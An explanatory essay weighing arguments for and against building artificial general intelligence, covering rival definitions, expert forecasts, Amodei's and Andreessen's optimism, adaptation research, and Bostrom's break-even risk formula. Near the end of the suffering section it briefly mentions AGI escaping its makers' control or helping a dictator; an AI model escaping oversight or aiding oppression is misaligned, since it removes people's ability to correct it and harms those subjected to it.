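# Should Artificial General Intelligence Be Pursued? The Arguments For and Against, and Whether It Would Be Deployed Responsibly

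## What AGI is and what the dispute over pursuing it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, as AlphaFold is for predicting protein structures. Several of the largest technology companies have declared AGI their goal, and since September 2026 some executives have claimed that it has arrived, which some researchers deny. Other critics hold that nobody should be building AGI, or not yet, or not under commercial pressure.

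*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing Gubrud's work, and Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. Neither Legg nor Goertzel set a test for when a system qualifies, and the definitions now in use set quite different ones.

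### Three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to work without a person directing each step. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the requirements about autonomy and economically valuable work.

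Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which grades a system on performance and generality. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The rating depends on the minimum level the system reaches across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so excelling at mathematics alone does not raise it. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging and thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

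They also criticized OpenAI's definition for two reasons. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear market value, and legal or ethical limits may keep a system from ever doing valuable work it is capable of. Their own scale therefore measures what a system could do. They treat autonomy separately, as a choice people make when they deploy the system.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program is intelligent without being general, and a chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. Aguirre points out that no single person meets this standard either. He focuses on the combination because he thinks it would let machines replace people wholesale, and he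 wants governments to prevent it. Someone who accepts both his definition and his policy can therefore oppose AGI and still welcome very capable systems that lack one of the three properties.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is a useful test case. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra can be given a goal and then research a topic, build a website or install software largely on its own. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

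Astra comes closer than OpenAI's earlier models to the autonomy in the charter's definition, but those scores don't show whether it outperforms people at most valuable work, because they don't compare it with human workers. OpenAI made no formal claim that Astra is AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, thinks that Astra falls short of OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks to the *Financial Times*.

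Astra fares better on the 2023 scale. Matching the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks is a much lower bar than top expertise, and Astra has at least some ability to cope with the unfamiliar. On ARC-AGI-3, which has a system play a new game without instructions, it scored 62.7% under the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. A rating of "Competent AGI" looks defensible, though Morris and colleagues cautioned that firm ratings would need a standard benchmark. Google DeepMind has since moved towards a stricter test. In its 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and regard a serious weakness in any one as a sign that a system will fail at tasks most people can do. The company's two approaches could easily give different results for the same model.

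In Aguirre's terms, Astra is close to what he calls "partial" AGI, which is expert at most tasks and has significant but limited autonomy. It is not full AGI. Autonomy's role is clearer if one imagines the same model able only to answer questions.

| Definition | Astra as launched | The same model, able only to answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Arguably "Competent AGI" | Arguably still "Competent AGI" |
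| Aguirre | At most "partial" AGI | Neither full nor partial AGI |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar spread using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it, but the pattern matches the public dispute over Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Some critics, including Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) in *Stop treating 'AGI'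 as the north-star goal of AI research*, conclude that AGI is too poorly defined to be a goal.

The loose definition at the start is good enough for most purposes. It leaves open whether AGI would act on its own, so any argument that depends on AGI doing so needs that as a separate premise.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Writers set different thresholds for this too. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every individual, while Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, in an essay that *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises, means systems that consistently beat large groups of specialists at tasks that take people years. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Tool AI answers, predicts or designs when asked and leaves decisions and actions to people. Agent AI pursues a goal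 over many steps and takes actions itself. People have long disagreed about whether useful systems can remain tools.

### Four questions that people run together

"Should we pursue AGI?" contains at least four questions, and people often answer one of them with evidence that bears on another.

Of the questions in dispute, whether AGI is possible comes closest to being technical. Aguirre, who wants to stop its development, reports a strong scientific consensus that it is possible. There is less agreement on whether current methods will produce it. Genewein notes that current models remain weak at continuous learning and at forming new concepts, and that researchers disagree about whether refining existing designs will fix this.

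People could disagree about whether AGI is desirable at all, even if it worked exactly as intended and wise people ran it. Someone who thinks a good life depends on being needed by others might not want it, and benchmark results have no bearing on that view.

Whether AGI is desirable now depends on what has to be in place first. Aguirre and Legg disagree about a great deal, but both treat timing as a separate question from whether AGI is desirable at all. Aguirre allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, but only after it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Legg, who works on AGI professionally, says that capability must not run ahead of safety, and he called a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models worth considering.

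The dispute is also about who should build AGI. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This promise makes sense only if some developers are better than others. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. Aguirre would take the decision away from the laboratories entirely and give it to humanity as a whole.

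The other three questions matter only if AGI is possible, and deciding that it is desirable does not settle when it should be built or by whom. The order is not quite strict, however. Someone who thinks AGI is undesirable no matter who builds it can still prefer one developer to another if she believes that somebody will build it regardless.

### What makes an argument valid, and what makes it sound

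An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, so a valid argument can have absurd premises. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A critic can therefore show either that the conclusion doesn't follow or that a premise is false.

The argument "AGI would cure most diseases, so OpenAI should build AGI now" is invalid as it stands. One could accept the premise and still think that the cures should wait for better safeguards, or that some other body should do the work. The argument uses an answer to the second question above to settle the third and fourth. A supporter can make it valid by adding a premise, such as "OpenAI should build now whatever would cure most diseases". The argument then depends almost entirely on the new premise, which is doubtful because it would apply even if the danger were enormous, or if safer and narrower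 systems could find the same cures. Adding missing premises like this is worthwhile because it makes the real disagreement explicit.

Shifting definitions can also invalidate an argument that looks valid. For example, someone might argue that AGI could replace people in nearly every job, that Astra is AGI, and that Astra could therefore replace people in nearly every job. The first premise is plausible if "AGI" has Aguirre's full sense, but the second is plausible only at the "Competent" level of the 2023 scale. No single meaning makes both premises plausible, and if the meaning changes between them, the conclusion does not follow.

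Premises about future technology are seldom certain, so in practice soundness is a matter of degree. If an argument needs three premises, each 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An argument that needs many uncertain premises is therefore weaker than it seems. But a failed argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, since a better argument may support it.

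### Who is pursuing AGI, and how near it may be

OpenAI's charter commits the company to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly, and in April 2026 Altman restated the aim as to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, plans first to solve intelligence and then to solve everything else. According to Aguirre, the founders of Anthropic and xAI also set out to build AGI, and Meta has said that it plans to develop AGI and release it openly.

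The label fits some of these companies better than others. Anthropic's mission statement, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, uses the term "transformative AI", and Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, notes that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term AGI. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, an investor in AI data centres, told President Trump in January 2025 that the goal was the superintelligence that would come after AGI.

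Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years, though in December 2025 he had still thought it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Legg raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to Inc. Russia. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and practised forecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. AGI in that survey has to surpass top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, as Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Another part is probably excess caution. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated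 it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. His evidence is mostly benchmarks and revenue, though, and a good record on those may not carry over to predicting when machines can do nearly everything.

### Six arguments

Three arguments for pursuing AGI and three against it carry most of the dispute:

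1. AGI would end suffering, so people ought to build it.
2. AGI could save the lives of people now alive, which makes even a high risk of death from it worth taking.
3. Someone will build AGI anyway, so it is better that careful developers get there first.
4. The benefits that people hope for are specific, and aiming at them directly is a better goal than aiming at generality.
5. AGI would damage human flourishing, even if it did what its makers intended.
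6. The developers who are building AGI lack sufficient reason to deploy it responsibly.

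## The argument that AGI would end suffering

People have already ended some kinds of suffering by learning what causes them. In 1967 smallpox struck 10 to 15 million people and killed nearly a quarter of them, according to the charity Giving What We Can. An eradication campaign wiped out the disease within about twelve years. Supporters of AGI hope that machines will eradicate most other diseases, and some hope they will also end poverty and mental illness.

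### The optimists' case

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) sets out the case in the most detail. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is much more than AGI usually means, so a machine that only matched capable people might not deliver what he forecasts.

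His central claim is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Most of them are new tools, such as CRISPR for editing genes or mRNA vaccines. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill limits the rate. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.

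McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the cures Amodei expects as prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and an end to most cancers. Amodei also expects cures for most mental illness over the same period. He calls all of this guesswork. He is less sure that AI will make poor countries rich than that it will invent cures, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy.

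The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is far less guarded. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a "universal problem solver" and says that more technology can solve any material problem. He expects markets to spread the gains. His firm was still promoting these ideas on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the manifesto.

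In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman argues that a shortage of intelligence and energy has long limited human progress, and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. Given good governance, people could then "theoretically have anything else". He says developers must first solve alignment, and superintelligence must then become cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country controlling too much of it.

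In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, in which he doubted that existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them (Fortune, 2026). Later that year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeated that medicine would probably bring AI's biggest humanitarian benefits, but it focused more than his earlier writing on what might delay those benefits, especially the rules for approving drugs.

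None of the three men promises an end to suffering. Andreessen denies being a utopian, and Altman expects some things to go badly wrong. Amodei writes that even after victories over disease and poverty, people would still be a threat to each other. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce, an older and more radical writer, proposed to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He predicted that it would be possible to date the world's last unpleasant experience. He expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering, and his argument does not depend on AGI.

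### The argument in premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Most suffering comes from problems that intelligence can solve.
2. AGI would supply that intelligence.
3. The solutions would reach those who suffer.
4. No comparable new suffering would arise.
5. Therefore AGI would end suffering.

This is invalid as it stands, because "most" in the opening premise cannot yield "end" in the conclusion. The gap is easier to see with some simple arithmetic. Let S be the amount of suffering in the world today, and let a be the share of it that comes from problems intelligence can solve. Let b be the fraction of those problems that AGI would actually solve, c the fraction of sufferers whom the solutions would reach, and N the new suffering that AGI would cause. What remains is then roughly

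S × (1 − a × b × c) + N

If a is 80%, b is 90% and c is 70%, about half of today's suffering would remain even if N were zero. These numbers are made up for illustration, and they are generous. Ending suffering requires a, b and c to all be 100% and N to be zero, but reducing it greatly only requires them to be fairly high and N to be small. The formula also favors the optimistic case, because it treats suffering as evenly spread, when the people whom cures reach last are often the ones who suffer most.

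So the premises, if true, support the weaker claim that AGI would greatly reduce suffering. The argument also needs a moral premise to support any conclusion about what people should do.

### Suffering that intelligence can relieve

The optimists' argument is strongest for disease. Parasites and faulty genes cause enormous misery, nobody wants to preserve them, and a discovery made once can help everyone who has the same illness. Amodei adds that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and addiction. If brain research follows the pattern of the rest of biology, intelligence can solve these problems too.

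War and oppression are different because more intelligence helps both sides of a conflict. Amodei worries that AI might help autocrats in particular by improving propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that a coalition of democracies could gain a lead in AI and use it well. That would require good political decisions over many years, so a research laboratory could not solve the problem on its own.

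Research on adaptation, the tendency of people to get used to better or worse circumstances, raises a further doubt. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had won nothing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend. If material abundance affects everyone as the prizes affected these winners, it will increase happiness much less than one would expect.

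With 22 winners, though, the study could have missed a real effect, and later work has found one. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large sums were still more satisfied with their lives, but the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers, 2023) found that among the least happy people in a large American sample, unhappiness fell as income rose to about $100,000 a year, but no further. The paper suggests heartbreak, bereavement and depression as examples of the misery that remains.

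People adapt less well to some kinds of harm. Lucas, in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards, and found that their life satisfaction dropped and recovered little. This supports part of the optimists' case, because it suggests that curing a disabling illness does more lasting good than making a comfortable person richer. The adaptation research therefore weakens Altman's argument about abundance more than Amodei's argument about cures. Altman himself partly concedes that people adapt to abundance when he writes that "wonders become routine".

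If people return to a set level of happiness whatever happens to them, Pearce's more ambitious answer is to raise that level. He argues that suffering depends on the nervous system and that genes help determine how much of it a person feels, so biotechnology could in principle remove it regardless of circumstances. People would still feel better or worse and respond to events, but even their lowest moods would be better than neutral.

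Some evidence suggests that a person can live near the top of that range. Habib and colleagues (2019, *British Journal of Anaesthesia*) described a Scottish woman who needed no painkillers after a normally painful hand operation and scored zero on tests of anxiety and depression. She had a rare deletion near a gene that helps break down anandamide, a pain-dulling substance in the body. She had also burned herself many times, and often noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. Pearce would reply that some other warning signal could replace pain. Perhaps it could, but nobody has built one that works as reliably. Ordinary happiness also seems to depend on very many genes. Bartels (2015), in a meta-analysis of twin studies, put the heritability of well-being at about 36%, which leaves much of the variation between people to other causes.

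If Pearce is right, intelligence could in principle relieve nearly all suffering, including grief and heartbreak. But this would require redesigning human feeling, which many people would refuse for themselves or their children. His view strengthens the argument's opening premise but makes it harder for the solutions to reach everyone.

### The supply of intelligence

Even a world full of brilliant scientists would have to wait for cells to grow. Amodei treats this as an economic problem. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence brings little when something else is scarce. He names five things that could hold a very intelligent system back:

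- the speed of the outside world, since experiments on cells, animals and people take time;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories outnumber the experiments that could decide between them;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that no one can predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws.

He thinks intelligence will eventually provide ways round many of these, such as replacing slow animal experiments with better laboratory models. This is why he forecasts a roughly tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical that a century's progress could happen in a single year.

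The time spent watching patients in trials limits how much AI could speed up a cure. Suppose a cure takes ten years to develop, including two years of watching patients. If AI does the other eight years' work ten times as fast, the cure takes 2.8 years, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast researcher could not get below two years. Amodei answers that AI could work on hundreds of cures in parallel, so the number of cures per year could rise tenfold even if each one still took years. That seems right for early research, but trials are harder to multiply because they need patients, doctors and hospitals, whose supply does not grow with the number of AI systems.

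Amodei's two essays seem to differ on how long testing takes. In 2024 he estimated about a year for a drug that works really well, and noted that regulators had approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. He argued that most trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. In 2026 he put the typical time in the American and European approval systems at seven to eight years, and warned that without reform a flood of new drugs would overload them. Both could be true, since better drugs would need smaller trials. But a drug that entered the typical process in the first year of his "compressed century" would reach patients near the end of it. Slowing ageing would take even longer to confirm, and he acknowledges that researchers might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

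Another objection is that intelligence has limits. An Asia Times article describes the view that becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, with only marginal improvements possible beyond a certain point. Machines would still have faster processing and better memory, but people can already get much of that from computers. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who expects a machine with an "IQ of 10,000" to see cures at a glance. It is weaker against Amodei's forecast, which relies heavily on having many more talented researchers who work faster, and doesn't require any of them to be unimaginably clever.

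A bigger weakness is his evidence. He infers from past breakthroughs that talent was the limiting factor, but he is looking only at projects that succeeded. For every neglected idea that turned out like CRISPR, many equally clever ones may have failed for reasons no one could have foreseen. If so, better researchers would raise the rate of discovery by less than he thinks. The best support for his view so far is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures much better than decades of hand-built models did. He acknowledges that it is a narrow tool, though, and whether narrow tools could bring most of the same cures as AGI is a separate dispute.

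### Cures that do not arrive

Tuberculosis has been curable for about seventy years. The World Health Organization, in its *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025*, estimated that 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and 1.23 million died. The standard treatment is about six months of antibiotics, and it works for nearly nine in ten patients with the ordinary form of the disease. Yet only about 8.3 million of those who fell ill that year were diagnosed. Some of the deaths come from drug-resistant strains, for which better medicines would help a great deal. Many of the others happen because a clinic is too far away, a test costs too much, or a patient cannot afford to miss work.

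Money explains part of this. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, puts the cost of massively suppressing or eradicating tuberculosis, malaria and HIV at $219 billion, and of ending hunger and malnutrition at $341 billion. The first sum is about $27 for each person alive. These estimates are rough, since the money might not achieve what the plans assume. The world could still pay if the true costs were several times higher, yet people often don't prevent deaths even when they know how and can afford to.

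Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich world and did little for the poor, and he expects corruption and distrust of new treatments to make this harder to prevent. Even on his optimistic view, the poor would not fully catch up in the first few years.

He also has some good replies. Medicines have a better record of reaching people than most technologies. New cures could be easier to deliver than old ones. A weak health system can manage a single injection more easily than six months of pills, and altering the mosquitoes that carry malaria would protect people who never see a doctor. AI could also help with delivery directly. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is valuable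 where radiologists are scarce. With the right organisation, a drug can reach people on a large scale. The drug company Merck gives away ivermectin, which controls river blindness, and local volunteers distribute it across much of Africa.

Andreessen relies on the market instead. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create and the rest goes to everyone else. But Nordhaus studied the American economy, where "everyone else" mostly means people who could afford the products. His estimate doesn't show how much of the value reaches people with no money to spend, whose suffering is at issue. Mobile phones, the optimists' favorite example, did become cheap enough for most of the world, but medical care often requires nurses as well as affordable products.

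Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building useful products, and both of these from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest step. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around electricity.

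They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill. American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its maker reported good results. But when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Doctors who remember such failures have good reason to test the next system slowly, even if it is much better.

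Optimists can point out that hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT within a few years, whereas electricity needed wires and new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a tool occasionally is very different from reorganising one's work around it. AI systems have improved a great deal since their essay appeared in early 2025, but that alone doesn't refute a claim about how slowly institutions change. The main disagreement is over whether AGI would speed up that change by doing the reorganising itself. Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually get around most obstacles, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the obstacles exist for good reason and that people will and should keep control of them.

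Wide distribution would therefore depend more on politics than on AGI itself. Amodei now takes a similar view. He fears an economy with very fast growth and very high inequality, and he suggests wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income to share the proceeds. Altman also makes wide access a condition of the good future he describes. The argument assumes that solutions would reach the people who are suffering, and both men want governments and companies to make that happen.

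### New sufferers

Animal farming is the clearest warning that solving a human problem can create suffering elsewhere. People wanted cheap meat, and breeders and engineers found ways to supply it. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg. Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 British broiler chickens shortly before slaughter and found that more than a quarter walked badly and about 3% could hardly walk.

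People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that fish farms killed a further 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. How much these animals suffer is uncertain, especially for fish. But if a chicken's suffering counts for even a small fraction of a person's, the total could rival a great deal of human misery. The last century of progress would then look much worse than it does when we count only people. An AGI that faithfully did what its users wanted could make factory farming even cheaper.

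Optimists reply that AGI could also make factory farming obsolete. Companies already grow small amounts of meat from cells, without raising and killing an animal for each meal, and AI might help them make it cheap. Amodei mentions this technology, though he recommends it for its effect on the climate. Pearce goes further and would redesign wild animals so that even predators and their prey no longer suffer. People are again part of the obstacle. Italy banned the sale of cell-grown meat in 2023 and Florida did in 2024, when hardly anyone was eating it yet.

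AI systems might themselves become able to suffer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) used several scientific theories of consciousness to list the features a conscious system should have, then checked existing AI systems against the list. It found no strong candidates for consciousness among them, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. These findings assume that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If consciousness requires a living body, as some researchers think, an AI system could have every feature on the list without being conscious.

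If AGI systems can suffer, the amount of suffering could be very large. In Amodei's scenario, millions of copies of a system run at 10 to 100 times human speed, so each million copies would do 10 to 100 million years of human-speed activity a year. If their experience kept pace with their processing, the copies of a badly designed system could together suffer on the scale of a large country's population. Both conditions are very uncertain, but no one knows how to rule them out. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines.

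A defender of AGI can answer in two ways. The first is that digital computers cannot have feelings at all, which is Pearce's view. He thinks a conventional computer cannot bind its separate operations into a single experience, so there would be nobody to suffer. The second is that designers could choose what their systems feel, whereas animals' feelings evolved without anyone choosing them. If people understood consciousness well enough, they could build minds that did useful work without distress. Nobody currently has that understanding, but companies are building the systems anyway.

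This argument leaves out the suffering that could follow if AGI escaped its makers' control or helped a dictator stay in power. Amodei deliberately omits most of that from his 2024 essay because he wanted to describe a world in which everything goes right. That is fair in an essay about what to hope for, but using the essay to argue for building AGI assumes that no comparable new suffering would arise.

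### Reducing suffering, and the price of delay

Optimists can defend the claim that if AGI is well aligned and its benefits spread widely, it would probably reduce human suffering from disease a great deal, and suffering from poverty by an amount that depends much more on politics. The word "end" fits single causes of suffering, such as smallpox, which has been eradicated, better than it fits suffering as a whole. Eliminating malaria and most inherited diseases would be an extraordinary achievement, even if grief and cruelty remained.

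Andreessen draws the much stronger practical conclusion that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls preventing an AI that would have saved people "a form of murder". He is right that delay has a downside. If AGI would one day save a million people a year, getting it a year later would mean a million more deaths, other things being equal.

But a pause in AI development could cause fewer deaths than its length suggests. Where drugs are held up in testing or delivery, faster research by AI only adds to the number waiting. A pause could also save lives if developers used it to prevent a disaster.

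Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is also too broad, because it would make a murderer of everyone who could help pay for tuberculosis treatment and doesn't. Some moral philosophers have come close to holding that view, but Andreessen shows no sign of accepting it. If failing to save people is less serious than killing them, then slowing AI is less serious too, particularly when the aim is to avoid killing people. His point is hardest to answer when it concerns people who are old or ill now and will not live to see a delayed cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how much risk would be worth taking for their sake.

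## The argument that AGI is worth a high risk of death

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people now alive could gain from building superintelligence even if it had a high chance of killing them all. Bostrom still thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, as he warned in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made him widely known.

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building AGI to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. The operation may kill the patient, but he will die soon without it. Whether he should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how long he could live without it, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available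 next year.

In his paper, Bostrom judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, whether or not they ever come to exist. Much of the dispute about the paper is over which view to take.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

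Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 140.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they had 60 years left after AGI instead of 1,400, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general formula also allows for better lives as well as longer ones:

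x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. In the 60-year case, doubling the quality of each year after AGI raises the limit from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case, doubling it hardly changes the limit because the limit is already close to 100%.

The argument allows a high risk of death even under pessimistic assumptions about medicine. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment and everyone else still has 40 years left. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk is still 77%. But nine people in ten would be running a risk of up to 77% for somebody else's benefit, so the gamble could be terrible for most people even if it raised the average.

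A critic in an online discussion of the paper also pointed out that Bostrom's formula gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97% of people die, so long as the survivors get their 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance. These are good replies, but they depend on considerations that the formula leaves out, and anyone who uses the 97% figure to defend a real launch has to take those into account.

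### When waiting stops paying

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. If safety research makes AGI less dangerous each year, waiting improves the odds, but some people die in the meantime. A simplified rule, which is not Bostrom's own but follows his reasoning, is to wait as long as

yearly rate of risk reduction × current risk > yearly mortality × chance of success

The left side is how much a year of research improves the chance of a good launch. The right side is roughly the loss from a year of deaths, since people who die while waiting miss a launch that might have saved them.

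Suppose the risk is 50%, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 2.5% of people die each year, as Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies. If we wait a year, the lower risk adds 5 percentage points to the average person's chance of survival and deaths during the wait subtract 1.25, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years the risk has fallen to 20%, and waiting is no longer worthwhile because another year would add 2 points and subtract 2.

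Bostrom's exact formula for the best waiting time also counts the years that people live while they wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year. In the same example, the formula puts the best launch date 9.4 years away, when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

The 2.5% mortality rate deserves more scrutiny than it has received. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Both numbers can be right, because most deaths come in old age, while his model spreads them evenly over time. But whether to wait ten years depends on how many people will die in those ten years. With 0.75% in the simplified rule, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 7%, which takes about 19 years. The best rate to use probably lies between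 the two, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Still, changing this assumption could nearly double the wait.

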